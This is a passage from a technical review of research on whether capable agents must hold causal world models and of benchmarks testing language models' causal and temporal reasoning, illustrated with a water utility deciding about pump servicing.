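Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of δ = 0.9 at depth 1,001 must still know the 30% probability to within 6.5 percentage points. But at depth 101, the possible error for the 1% event is more than one percentage point, so a capable agent could treat the event as impossible. This is a serious gap when the late effect that matters is a rare disaster.

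Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

Goal depth is different from delay, because many of the subgoals have no deadline and a deep goal might take a minute or a year. The theorem guarantees that the agent knows what each action does in the next step. A service can affect breakdowns four months later only if something carries its effect through the steps between, which in this case is the wear on the seals. The agent would have to see that wear, and the utility's sensors may not measure it.

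An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model. Suppose its goal is to have a tripped pump running one step from now, and it can either restart the pump or wait. The right choice depends only on which action is more likely to work. If that is restarting, the agent will restart the pump whether the chance of success is 51% or 99%, so the figure can't be inferred from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on one-step goals puts no limits on what these probabilities could be. Similarly, a system could perfectly minimise this month's spending without having learned that servicing prevents breakdowns.

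Reaching deep goals also doesn't require knowing how variables affect each other within one time step. Suppose an hourly log records whether a motor is hot and whether it vibrates:

| | Vibrating | Still |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | 40% | 10% |
| Cool | 10% | 40% |

The log fits both the explanation that heat causes vibration and the explanation that vibration causes heat. If heat causes vibration, keeping the motor cool would reduce the share of hours with vibration from 50% to 20%. If vibration causes heat, cooling would leave the share at 50%. An agent with no way to cool the motor can plan well using the combined probabilities of heat and vibration, but it may fail once someone installs a fan. Adapting to a changed environment therefore takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

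### Hidden states, memory and average performance

Several papers from 2026 drop the assumptions that are least realistic for real agents. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) calls such results selection theorems, which derive what an agent must contain from how well it performs.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the whole state. An agent that chooses partly at random must still learn its environment if it reaches each goal with more than half the best possible probability. Cifuentes also shows that the original result requires far fewer goals than the full set. The number required grows exponentially with depth, while the total number of goals of a given depth grows doubly exponentially.

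The earlier theorem requires a minimum performance on every goal, so the guarantee is lost if the agent fails one goal completely. Nayebi requires good performance only on average. But if the agent cannot see everything, its bets at even odds may reveal little about what it has learned. The best answer to "will this pump break down within a year?" is no whether the risk is 17.5% or 35%, so an agent could answer every such question correctly without knowing that a service halves the risk. Nayebi therefore varies the odds. If the agent can bet either on a breakdown or on a lottery that wins 25% of the time, it should choose the breakdown when the risk is 35% and the lottery when it is 17.5%. A series of such bets with different lottery odds recovers the agent's probability of a breakdown. The utility should therefore test a system at the risk levels where its decision would change.

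Nayebi also shows the limits of this method. Good performance on these tasks can reveal what an action would do, but generally not counterfactuals, such as whether servicing would have saved the pump that failed in March. It also doesn't determine which variables cause which within a time step.

Delayed effects often require memory. Suppose two pumping stations look identical in August, but one has had faulty seals all year, and only its spring readings gave any sign of this. The stations need different actions in August. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that the agent's memory must distinguish two such cases if its total loss, compared with the best policy, is less than

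½ × ρ × γ^T × g

Here ρ is the minimum probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the situation, γ is the discount factor, T is the number of steps until then, and g is the cost of choosing wrongly. With ρ = 1, g = $4,000 and γ = 0.99 per day, the limit is about $600 if the situation arises after 120 days, but only $51 if it arises after 365 days, because the later mistake is discounted more heavily. An agent that loses $100 overall must remember the faulty seals in the first case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it does in the second. The longer it takes for a difference to matter, the weaker the evidence a good overall score provides that the agent remembers it.

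### Applying the theorems to a real system

All these results show what an agent must know if it performs well across a specified range of changes or goals, but they don't show that any present system performs that well. A vendor can't use them to argue that its system must understand pumps because it scores well on other tasks. The theorems would support that conclusion only if tests showed that the system performed well across changes to the utility's own environment, including changes to the variables behind the late effects.

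Here, "contains a world model" means only that someone could compute the model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues state that their proof does not show whether the agent uses the model to plan. A system could also know the causes but plan badly, and its knowledge would then not be evident from its poor choices.

The utility can still borrow the examiner's procedure. It could ask a system to decide about standby crews under many conditions, and infer the risks the system assumes from the points where its decision switches. If the system gives up standby at the same q whether or not the pump is serviced, it is treating servicing as useless. This would check only the cases in the test, but the utility wouldn't have to wait a year for breakdowns.

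### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

Passive data, meaning records of what other people observed and did, can teach a system how to find out what causes what, even though such data often cannot settle the question. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed this. The result bears on one objection to language models, which is that they learn mainly from passive data.

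Their main experiment used an artificial world of five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in every episode. An expert program first intervened on each variable to see what changed, and then chose the action that would raise a target variable the most. A second program learned only by imitating records of the expert. In those records, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the imitator act in new worlds where D had the strongest influence on E. It ran its own interventions, found the link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simple rules based on correlation.

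In a harder version with ten variables, the program received a cue showing which five mattered. It learned to experiment on only those five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

This looks like the opposite of the brake-light result. Both systems learned by imitation, but Lampinen and colleagues gave theirs records of deliberate experiments, which had already separated causes from coincidences, and let it run its own experiments before pursuing the goal. When it could only observe, it could no longer work out the new causal links. The records were also unlimited in number and came from an expert that acted optimally, which makes them much better training data than a maintenance log.

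Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word, could also apply the strategy to new cases after seeing a few examples of experiments with explanations and reasoning. Explanations also helped the smaller agents, even when the training data alone could not separate two possible causes. Such explanations may be an important advantage of learning from text, because people often write down why something happened as well as what happened.

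When a decision's effects come late, knowing how to experiment helps only if the results arrive in time. The program in the five-variable world received the result of each intervention immediately. During the utility's year-long trial on 50 pumps, an agent would have to rely on what it had already learned.

### Causal structure inside language models

A language model may have been trained on hundreds of manuals that explain how worn seals cause breakdowns. It can learn the direction of causation from them without any experiment, but not the strength of the effect at this utility. Whether such knowledge amounts to causal reasoning is disputed. Willig and co-authors, cited by Lampinen and colleagues, argued that language models only recite causal facts from their training text and so should not be able to generalise beyond them. The Chinchilla result is evidence against the strongest form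 of that claim, because the model applied a strategy to cases that the examples did not contain.

Researchers can also look inside the network. Richens and Everitt discuss a 2022 study by Li and colleagues, who trained a small GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model received only sequences of moves, but it developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training data. A model that had only memorised which moves tend to follow each other would be unlikely to respond this way.

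The experiment shows that the model represents the current state of the board and uses that representation. Richens and colleagues point out that this is less than a world model in their sense, which also predicts how actions change the state. They also warn about probes, the small programs that researchers usually train in such studies to read a feature from a network's internal activity. If a probe succeeds, the knowledge may lie in the network, in the probe or partly in each. Li and colleagues ran a stronger test by altering the representation, which showed that the network's own output depends on it.

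Othello is also an easy case in one respect, because the moves so far determine the board exactly, whereas maintenance records don't determine how worn a pump's seal is. A network trained on those records could clearly represent each pump's recorded history and still have no representation of the seal's wear, which determines when the pump will fail.

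## Testing causal reasoning with written problems and experiments

A network's internal activity is hard to interpret, so researchers mostly test causal reasoning with problems whose answers they already know. But a system can often find the right answer without working out any causes. Doing so is easiest with yes/no questions from a published template and hardest when the system must run its own experiments. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) surveyed existing tests and found that many use multiple-choice questions, which make shortcuts easier, while few require the system to predict what an intervention would do.

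### Yes/no questions and their shortcuts

CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is a program that generates causal questions. It selects a causal graph, a set of probabilities and one of ten question types, and turns them into a short story that ends in a yes/no question. It calculates the correct answer from the graph and the probabilities. A model can't pass by memorising old questions, since the program can generate new ones at any time.

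Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions this way. GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5% when they reasoned before answering, compared with 81.4% and 84.4% when they didn't. The researchers then trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that takes a vote among many decision trees. It received only surface features of each question, such as its length, its first, second and last probabilities, and whether it contained words like "increase". It scored 86.8% without any information about which variable affects which.

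Most questions about whether an action would make an outcome more likely can be answered by comparing two numbers in the text. The first is the chance of the outcome without the action, and the second is the chance with it. This shortcut gives the right answer almost every time, even when the question contains seven probabilities. It fails on the pump records, where the serviced pumps broke down more often even though servicing halves the risk.

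Questions about collider bias have an even simpler shortcut. Collider bias is a misleading correlation between two causes of the same effect, which appears when someone looks only at cases selected for that effect. For example, if either heat or vibration can set off a pump's alarm, the two may appear correlated among pumps whose alarms went off. In CLadder, the answer to these questions depends only on the wording. It is always no if the question asks whether X affects Y, and always yes if it asks whether X does not affect Y. The random forest got all of them right.

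Clarke and colleagues also deleted information that a causal calculation needs. Each question begins with background conditions and a description of the graph. Without these, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers then deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them, which made the answer impossible to calculate. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Some answers also depended on irrelevant words. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but almost never did after the researchers changed "hard-working" to "working".

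These results show that a high CLadder score is poor evidence of causal reasoning. They don't settle whether the models can reason causally, because a capable reasoner could also answer many of the altered questions. If a question lists the chance of a breakdown for every combination of duty and service, a reader can guess much of the graph without the description. Some of the numbers are also unnecessary, because knowing which story a question uses is often enough to predict the answer.

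Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data. More than 40,000 of these questions are public, and training on 16,000 of them raised the scores of four open-weight models from between 52% and 64% to above 94%. But this explanation fits some of the scores badly. GPT-5.2 with reasoning got only 58.6% of the collider questions right, even though those questions have the simplest pattern. On one type of counterfactual question, GPT-5.5 with reasoning reached 94% while the random forest did no better than guessing, so the forest's shortcuts can't account for GPT-5.5's score.

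The paper's comparison with another test, CounterBench, is also hard to interpret. The seven commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench's counterfactual questions, which is no better than guessing. All seven come from OpenAI, so the result can't be extended to Claude or Gemini. The prompt asked for one-word answers, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same despite being years apart, which suggests that the format or the test itself may partly explain the low scores. The random forest scored 79.1%. If the OpenAI models had relied on the same shortcuts as the forest, they should have beaten guessing here too.

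### Invented systems with every rule stated

A model can't rely on familiar stories if the system in the question is new and its names are meaningless. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) used a language model to write such systems as computer code, with up to ten variables each. The model under test receives every rule and only has to work out what follows from a change.

In one of these systems, the value of "mevu" depends on "belu", which is true or false, and on a hidden input, which is m or n. With input m, mevu is T if belu is true and F if it is false. With input n, mevu is Y if belu is true and N if it is false. Suppose mevu is Y, and we want to know what it would have been if belu had been false. Only input n can produce Y, so the hidden input is n. With the same input and belu set to false, mevu would have been N.

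Any counterfactual can be answered by inferring the hidden conditions from what happened, making the change, and applying the rules again. When several hidden conditions fit the observation, as with the pump that failed in March, CauSim accepts any outcome that one of them would produce.

GPT-5.5 answered 44.7% of the questions correctly when the names were meaningless and 60.9% when the systems used medical terms. An answer counts as correct only if the model gives the right value for every variable. In a ten-variable system, a model that gets each variable right 92% of the time, independently of the others, will get all ten right only about 43% of the time (0.92^10). A model can therefore score low even if it is fairly reliable at each step. A low score still matters for decisions, because a decision may affect a later outcome through just as many steps.

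The 16-point gap between the two sets may not be due to the names alone, since the sets contain different systems. Astorga and colleagues also did not run all the models with the same settings. Settings can matter a great deal, as when reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2's CLadder score from 76.3% to 91.7%. An agent that can run code might avoid most of these errors by executing the rules, which is how the benchmark obtains its own answers.

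### Open what-if questions

Real decisions rarely come with a complete list of rules. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open questions about science, history and society, taken from websites such as Quora and Worldbuilding Stack Exchange. Each asks what would follow if some fact were different. The questions have no single right answer, so the benchmark grades the explanation.

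A language model, GPT-5.4, grades the answers. It first breaks each answer into claims and the causal links between them. The process score is the share of these links that the answer clearly states. The rubric score rates the answer on criteria written for that question, such as whether it covers the main mechanisms and respects physical limits. The final score is the average of the two. GPT-5.5 did best with 64.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1%. The other four models scored between 52% and 56%.

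The process score checks whether an answer states a link, not whether the link is true. A system could earn full marks for a link by falsely claiming that cancelling the services will make the pumps last longer because mechanics will no longer disturb the seals. An answer that mentions the cancelled services and then the water shortages, without connecting them, would earn nothing for the link, although both events are real. Only the rubric score could penalise the false claim, and only if its criteria cover it.

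The final scores agreed fairly well with those of human raters, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the raters themselves. Among answers that scored below 60%, the most common fault for every model was a missing or unsupported causal step, which occurred in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Some of these answers also dropped the question's premise partway through and reasoned about the real world instead. This happened in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and in 30% to 39% of the other models'.

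This test is the closest to the utility asking a system to write a case for cancelling the services. A high score would mean that the case is well explained, but an engineer would still have to check whether it is correct.

### When the system must run its own experiments

In all the tests described so far, the system received evidence that someone else had gathered. Tests that require the system to run experiments are harder to pass without causal reasoning, because it has to decide what to try next.

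*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) gave adults and six language models from 2025 the same puzzle. A machine switches on when certain objects are on it, and the player can test any combination of four objects. On some machines any one of these objects is enough, while others need all of them at once. With 16 possible sets of objects and two rules, there are 32 possible explanations. The rule that requires all of the objects is harder to discover. If A and B together switch the machine on, the cause could be A alone, B alone or the combination, so the player also has to test them separately.

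On machines with the harder rule, GPT-5 identified both the rule and the objects in 22 of 24 games, while the adults succeeded in 34 of 51. The other five models solved between 1 and 15 of 24. When they succeeded, GPT-5 needed about 10 tests and the adults about 11. Samiei and colleagues also report that even strong models generally scored below the "top" humans on this rule, but they define top humans as those with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them.

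Systems with more variables show that an agent can predict well with the wrong causes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, placed agents in a simulated laboratory where hidden rules determine the properties of crystals. The agent studies one crystal and then predicts the resonance frequency of another that follows the same rules. It must also state the causal graph, which receives its own score:

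graph score = 2 × correct arrows / (arrows named + arrows that exist)

An agent that names nine arrows, four of which are among the eight that exist, scores 8/17 = 0.471. GPT-5.2 also averaged 0.471 on six-variable systems when it could only observe, although it predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time.

The two results can differ this much because the agent sees all the other properties of the second crystal. It needs the equation for the frequency, but not the rules for how those properties affect each other. Similarly, the utility could predict breakdowns from seal wear without knowing that service reduces the wear, but it needs to know this once it has to decide about the services. When GPT-5.2 could run experiments as well as observe, its graph score rose to 0.80, while its accuracy fell to 80%.

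Many of the agents' failures in CausaLab came from stopping too early. Both successful and failed runs left about half of the permitted experiments unused. In the failed runs, the final hypothesis typically contradicted data the agent had already collected.

A classical statistical method can still beat some language models at finding a causal graph. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tested the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes the link between two variables if they are no longer correlated after accounting for others, and it adds a direction wherever the remaining correlations allow only one. To settle the other directions, the researchers had the algorithm experiment on the variable with the most undecided links and note which neighbours changed.

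This method earned a graph score of 42.7%, against 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22.9% for GPT-5.4. Random graphs scored 23.6%, slightly more than GPT-5.4, because the correct graphs contain many arrows. The five-variable systems, for example, have arrows between six of the ten possible pairs. About 67% of the arrows the PC method named were correct, compared with 35% or 36% for the language models, which named arrows on weaker evidence. Deb and colleagues call their results a calibration report for the benchmark. Both language models are now several releases old.

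### Where experiments go wrong

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to find the direct causes of an outcome within a fixed budget. The variables had random names, and an experiment used more of the budget than an observation. The researchers traced each wrong answer to the step that caused it.

To identify a direct cause, an agent needs a controlled experiment, in which it changes one variable and holds the others fixed. Suppose that each unit of load on a pump adds 2 units of vibration, that each unit of vibration adds 0.5 alarms, and that load affects alarms only through vibration. If the agent raises the load by one unit and lets the vibration change, it will see 2 × 0.5 = 1 extra alarm and may wrongly conclude that load is a direct cause. If it raises the load while holding the vibration fixed, the number of alarms won't change.

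Liu and colleagues found that in 94.5% of the errors they traced, the agent had drawn its conclusion before gathering adequate evidence. Usually it had never experimented on the variable, or had done so without controlling the others. This percentage may be somewhat too high, because the analysis counted a variable as untested if the agent had studied it only through ordinary observations, even with a sound statistical method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better when it didn't have to design the experiments. Given the results of controlled experiments, it named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. Given the same amount of data from uncontrolled experiments, it did so in only 9, so it often failed to notice that the evidence was unsuitable.

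These failures were avoidable on the standard budget. With that budget, a fixed procedure that screens the variables and then runs one controlled experiment on each found the exact set of causes in 299 of 300 trials. With a fifth of the budget, it succeeded in only 60 of 300, so an agent's failure there would be weaker evidence of poor causal reasoning.

The strongest current models are also much better than the average. GPT-6 Astra found the right causes in every case and ran controlled experiments without being told to. A model's price and maker don't reliably predict this ability. On a harder set of problems, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper type of model, succeeded in 91% of cases, compared with 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

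To decide whether to cancel the services, the utility needs to know only the total effect of service on breakdowns, including the part that passes through seal wear. A trial that assigns services at random and leaves everything else alone measures this effect. The utility needs to know the direct causes when someone may change a step in between, for example by fitting a mounting that stops a heavy load from making the pump vibrate. A system that can run experiments must therefore also recognise whether it has to find the total effect or the direct causes.

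### What training, tools and instructions repair

The table shows the effects of five of the remedies researchers have tried for these weaknesses. Each effect is reported using its own benchmark's measure, so the rows can't be compared.

| Change | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on invented systems | Questions with every variable right | 14.7% | 39.2% | Astorga and colleagues |
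| Checking the hypothesis against the data before answering | Correct predictions | 48% | 60% | Yang and colleagues |
| A budget 125 times larger | Exact set of causes | 17% | 78% | Liu and colleagues |
| A limit on the size of each purchase of data | Exact set of causes | 21% | 64% | Liu and colleagues |
| Statistical tools for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Graph score | 31.7% | 28.0% | Deb and colleagues |

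Astorga and colleagues trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions to questions about invented systems. It then came close to GPT-5.5 on new systems of the same kind. CLadder gives a reason for caution, because training on a generator's questions can also teach a model the generator's patterns. The results on medical systems, which were not in the training data, are better evidence of a general skill. The model's score on these rose from 18.3% to 31.1%, about half of GPT-5.5's.

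More money led the agents in Causal Discovery Bench to test more variables, but they ran controlled experiments only with the largest budget, and then in only 15% of runs. As their budget grew, neglected variables fell from 90% of errors to none, while experiments without controls rose from 6% to 81%.

Limiting the size of each purchase worked better because the limit was close to the number of samples that a reliable experiment needs, so the agent in effect didn't have to choose that number. A written five-step procedure also helped. Three models that had never run a controlled experiment on their own ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per task when they had the procedure. They then found the exact causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases, so the procedure helped some models much more than others.

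The evidence on statistical tools is mixed. In tests by Liu and colleagues, agents with four basic tools and the standard budget did better than agents with no tools and 125 times as much money, because the tools let them learn more from cheap observations. In tests by Deb and colleagues, similar tools made the results slightly worse. The agents spent more steps on statistical tests, ran fewer experiments and named fewer arrows. That benchmark provided only 15 to 50 observations per system, which was probably too few for the tools to help much.

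The success with observations also depends on a condition that makes the task easier: in Causal Discovery Bench, the agent can observe every variable that affects more than one other. The utility's logs don't meet that condition, because they don't record whether a pump sounds rough. The same tools could give a precise but wrong estimate from those logs, and only an experiment or a better log would reveal the error.

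### A test protocol

The utility can run a useful test of its own with the pump table from the beginning. The first step is to replace the familiar names, so that the system can't answer from what it has read about pumps. Heavy duty becomes "morv", service becomes "telk" and breakdown becomes "dask":

| | Telk | No telk |
|---|---|---|
| Morv | 24 of 80 units dask | 12 of 20 units dask |
| No morv | 1 of 20 units dask | 8 of 80 units dask |

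The tester asks whether dask would be more common or less common if every unit had telk than if none did, or whether there is too little information to tell. The tester asks four versions of this question, stating each time that nothing else affects more than one of the three variables.

| Version | Arrows given | Numbers given | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | morv → telk, morv → dask, telk → dask | all | less common (17.5% against 35%) |
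| B | telk → morv, morv → dask, telk → dask | all | more common (25% against 20%) |
| C | none | all | too little information |
| D | same as A | only the "no morv" row | too little information |

Versions A and B have the same numbers but opposite answers. In A, morv is a confounder, so the system must compare units within each morv group. In B, telk turns many units into morv, which makes them more likely to dask. This is part of telk's effect, so the system must compare the overall rates. A system that always makes the same one of these comparisons will get one version wrong.

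Versions C and D test whether the system recognizes that something is missing. Zhao and colleagues describe two opposite errors. Some GPT models claimed causal relations that did not exist, while some Qwen models answered that there was not enough information when the text contained enough. Versions C and D detect the first error, and versions A and B detect the second.

To run the test:

1. Write at least 20 sets of four questions, each set with new names and numbers. In some sets, choose numbers that give A and B the same answer, so that no fixed rule works.
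2. Ask each question in a separate conversation, with the same reasoning settings, tools and instructions that the system will have at work. In version D, leave out all totals, because the system could use them to recover the missing row by subtraction.
3. Count a set as passed only if all four answers are right. Random guessing among three answers passes one set in 81.
4. Train a simple program on the surface features of half the questions, as Clarke and colleagues recommend, and try it on the other half. If it beats guessing by a clear margin, rewrite the questions. Keep them private, so that they don't end up in a model's training data.
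5. Let the system experiment on a small simulated system with invented names, for instance one in a spreadsheet. Include a chain like the one from load through vibration to alarms, and a variable that is correlated with the outcome but has no effect on it. Set a budget, and ask the system for the direct causes and for the result of a change it has not tried.

In the last step, the tester should keep a record of every experiment as well as the final answer. The record shows whether the system held other variables fixed when it needed to, whether its conclusion fits all the data it received, and whether it stopped with most of its allotted experiments unused. Running a fixed statistical procedure with the same allotment is also useful. If the procedure succeeds where the system fails, the allotted experiments could provide enough evidence for the correct answer.

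Twenty sets are enough to identify a poor system, but passing them all doesn't show that a system is reliable. A system that fails one set in seven would still pass all twenty about 5% of the time. If a mistake would have serious consequences, the utility needs several hundred sets, which a short program can generate from the same four versions.

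## Testing the sense of order, duration and simultaneity

A system can identify causes correctly and still get the timing wrong. The utility's agent might correctly attribute breakdowns to worn seals but book one crew for two jobs at once, or open a valve based on an hour-old pressure reading.

### What a language model has to go on

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens are in order and the text may contain dates, but the model has no clock. It computes nothing between two messages, so it cannot distinguish a gap of a minute from a gap of a month unless someone adds the time to the text.

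A model could estimate how much time has passed while it writes from the number of tokens it has produced. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six open models connect length with time. The models read pairs of chatbot replies and judged which had taken longer to generate. From the text alone, they were right 67% to 92% of the time. In a second test, they also saw both token counts and timestamps showing that the longer reply had taken less time. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, followed the timestamps in 99% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in only 16% and usually chose the longer reply.

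Models can also treat a date in the text as the present. Zhang and Rayz (2025), in *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference*, set "now" to different dates along a timeline and asked four models how close various events were to it. The ratings peaked at the chosen date and fell on both sides for about 50 years, a range that covers most maintenance decisions. Beyond that range, some models became erratic.

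### How models represent time internally

Researchers have used probes to look for representations of time inside neural networks. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), cited in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026), found that language models encode coordinates in space and time.

*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how closely a model's internal representations of dates follow a straight line from earlier to later. In languages with plenty of training text, models with straighter lines did better at date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. This is a correlation between models, so the straighter lines may not cause the better answers. Years also formed a clearer line than months and days, which matter more for maintenance.

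Language models seem to have a separate mechanism for remembering the order of events within a text. Attention heads are the components a model uses to look up earlier parts of its text. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found that when an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model recalled events, one head in each carried far more information about the order of those events than the other heads did.

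An agent that supervises several repairs must track several durations at once. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* studies models that update two timers in the same internal activity, and cites evidence that quantities represented together can interfere with each other. These representations depend on what the text contains, so they do not give a model a clock.

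### Thirteen relations between intervals

Since jobs take time, two of them can be related in more ways than "before" and "after". The computer scientist James Allen listed all the possibilities in 1983. Suppose the utility closes a water main from 8:00 to 12:00:

| Job | Time | Relation to the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Check the permit | 6:00–7:00 | before |
| Warn households | 7:00–8:00 | meets |
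| Direct traffic | 7:00–10:00 | overlaps |
| Tag the valves | 8:00–9:00 | starts |
| Replace a seal | 9:00–11:00 | during |
| Test the pressure | 11:00–12:00 | finishes |
| Hand out bottled water | 8:00–12:00 | equals |

Each of the first six relations also has a converse, such as "after" for "before", which makes thirteen in all. Combining known relations can yield new ones. For example, if the seal replacement falls during the closure, and the closure meets the refilling of the main, then the replacement comes before the refilling. A planner that mistook "overlaps" for "before" would wrongly treat the traffic crew as free at 8:00 and give it a second job.

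Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 360 short narratives that mostly place events relative to each other instead of giving dates. Each of five inexpensive models had to state the relation between every pair of events, in both directions, in a single table. A typical narrative has 17 events, so its table has 17 × 16 = 272 entries. The whole run cost about $9.

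Because 61% of the pairs are "before", the main measure is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the thirteen relations and so gives rare relations the same weight as common ones. Each F1 score uses the same formula as the graph score in CausaLab.

| System | Correct, all pairs | Macro-F1 | Correct, answered pairs | Pairs with conflicting entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45% | 0.270 | 75% | 0.3% |
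| GPT-6-Luna | 35% | 0.215 | 73% | 6.4% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 33% | 0.128 | 57% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 20% | 0.119 | 59% | 37.6% |
| Always answering "before" | 61% | 0.058 | 61% | – |

The fifth model, Mistral-Nemo, produced almost no usable answers.

The low scores for all pairs are largely due to formatting errors. The scoring program discarded a whole row if it had one symbol too many or too few, and DeepSeek lost 40% of its answers, mostly this way. When the researchers recovered what they could from the damaged rows, DeepSeek matched the score of the rule of always answering "before". The scores on answered pairs are a better guide to temporal reasoning, although short narratives are overrepresented among those pairs.

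Partial overlap was the clearest weakness. No model scored above 0.07 on either of the two overlap relations. These relations make up only 2.5% of the pairs, so the estimate is rough, but DeepSeek labelled 24% of the "overlaps" pairs as "before", the error that would double-book the traffic crew. Flashbacks were also difficult. DeepSeek correctly judged which of two events came first at least 91% of the time when either the narrative or the list of events presented them in their true order, but 74% of the time when both presented the later event first.

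Logical consistency was a poor sign of accuracy. DeepSeek almost never contradicted itself, yet a quarter of its answers were wrong. When a program changed as few answers as possible to make each table consistent, accuracy on the answered pairs barely changed. A consistency check can show that a system like Qwen3.7-Flash is unreliable, but it can't show that one like DeepSeek is accurate. Most errors seem to come from misreading the text. When DeepSeek gave a wrong answer about events at least two sentences apart, it rarely had the correct relations it needed to work out the right one.

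The answer key also contains logical contradictions in 32 of the 360 narratives, because the annotators assumed that if A "meets" B and B "meets" C, then A "meets" C. Leaving out these narratives did not change the ranking.

### Sorting events and finding overlaps

Putting events in order is simpler than relating intervals, and reasoning before answering makes a large difference. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to put shuffled lists of twentieth-century events in order. They first checked that the model could state the year of each event, so any mistakes would be in the ordering. It sorted every pair correctly, but only 45% of lists of five, 10% of lists of ten and no list of twenty.

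The long lists were still nearly in the correct order. For twenty events, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.87. The share of pairs in the correct order is (1 + τ) / 2, or 93.5%, so on average about 12 of the 190 pairs were reversed. If one of those pairs was a breakdown and its repair, the repair could look like the cause of the breakdown.

GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking made no such errors when sorting up to 43 US presidents. GPT-4.1 got no list of 30 or more presidents entirely right. When asked to pick out the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia and then sort them, it failed all 100 times, while GPT-5 did the task perfectly. Presidents are an unusually familiar sequence, though, so success with them is weaker evidence that a model can sort a list of events at one utility.

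*Living in the Moment* (2024) introduced CoTempQA, a benchmark dedicated to questions about what was happening at the same time. It covers facts that share the same period, partly overlap, or fall within the period of another, as well as mixtures of these. Later results suggest that difficulty depends on how many periods a question involves. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman found that models were over 90% accurate at judging whether a president could have witnessed an event. When a question involved several overlapping lifetimes, the models more often ruled out combinations that were possible. In tests using the narratives by Sakhawat and colleagues, inexpensive models still had trouble with partial overlap in October 2026. Neither of these last two studies included the strongest current models.

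A model's answer can also depend on how a question identifies a moment. Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025), in *Temporal Referential Consistency*, asked who employed a scholar right before January 1949, and who employed him right before Concordia Seminary, where he started that month. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer to both versions of such questions only 34% to 42% of the time. These low rates overstate its difficulty with time, because it lacked many of the facts and the scoring counted different wordings of the same answer as different answers.

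If a log records start and end times, a short program can sort the entries and work out all thirteen relations exactly. This avoids most of these failures, so the utility has no reason to let a language model do the work from memory. But some events appear only in emails and crew notes, where the model can still misread their order. Log times can also be wrong, for instance if a mechanic enters Monday's repair on Wednesday, after the pump has failed again. Sorting by those times would then wrongly put the repair after the second failure.

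### Planning steps that can run in parallel

Suppose a repair requires draining the pump (30 minutes), fetching a seal kit (50 minutes) and then fitting the seal (40 minutes). With two mechanics, the first two steps can run in parallel, so the repair takes

max(30, 50) + 40 = 90 minutes

With one mechanic, the work takes 30 + 50 + 40 = 120 minutes. The planner must identify which steps depend on each other and which require the same person.

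*Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on such problems with 5 to 100 steps. A plan counted as correct only if it broke no rules and took the shortest possible time. When the models wrote the schedule themselves, they got 96% of 5-step plans right and 5% of 100-step plans. In another method, the models listed only the steps, durations and dependencies, and CP-SAT, a program that searches for the best schedule, did the scheduling. This method averaged 94% over all sizes and 83% with 100 steps.

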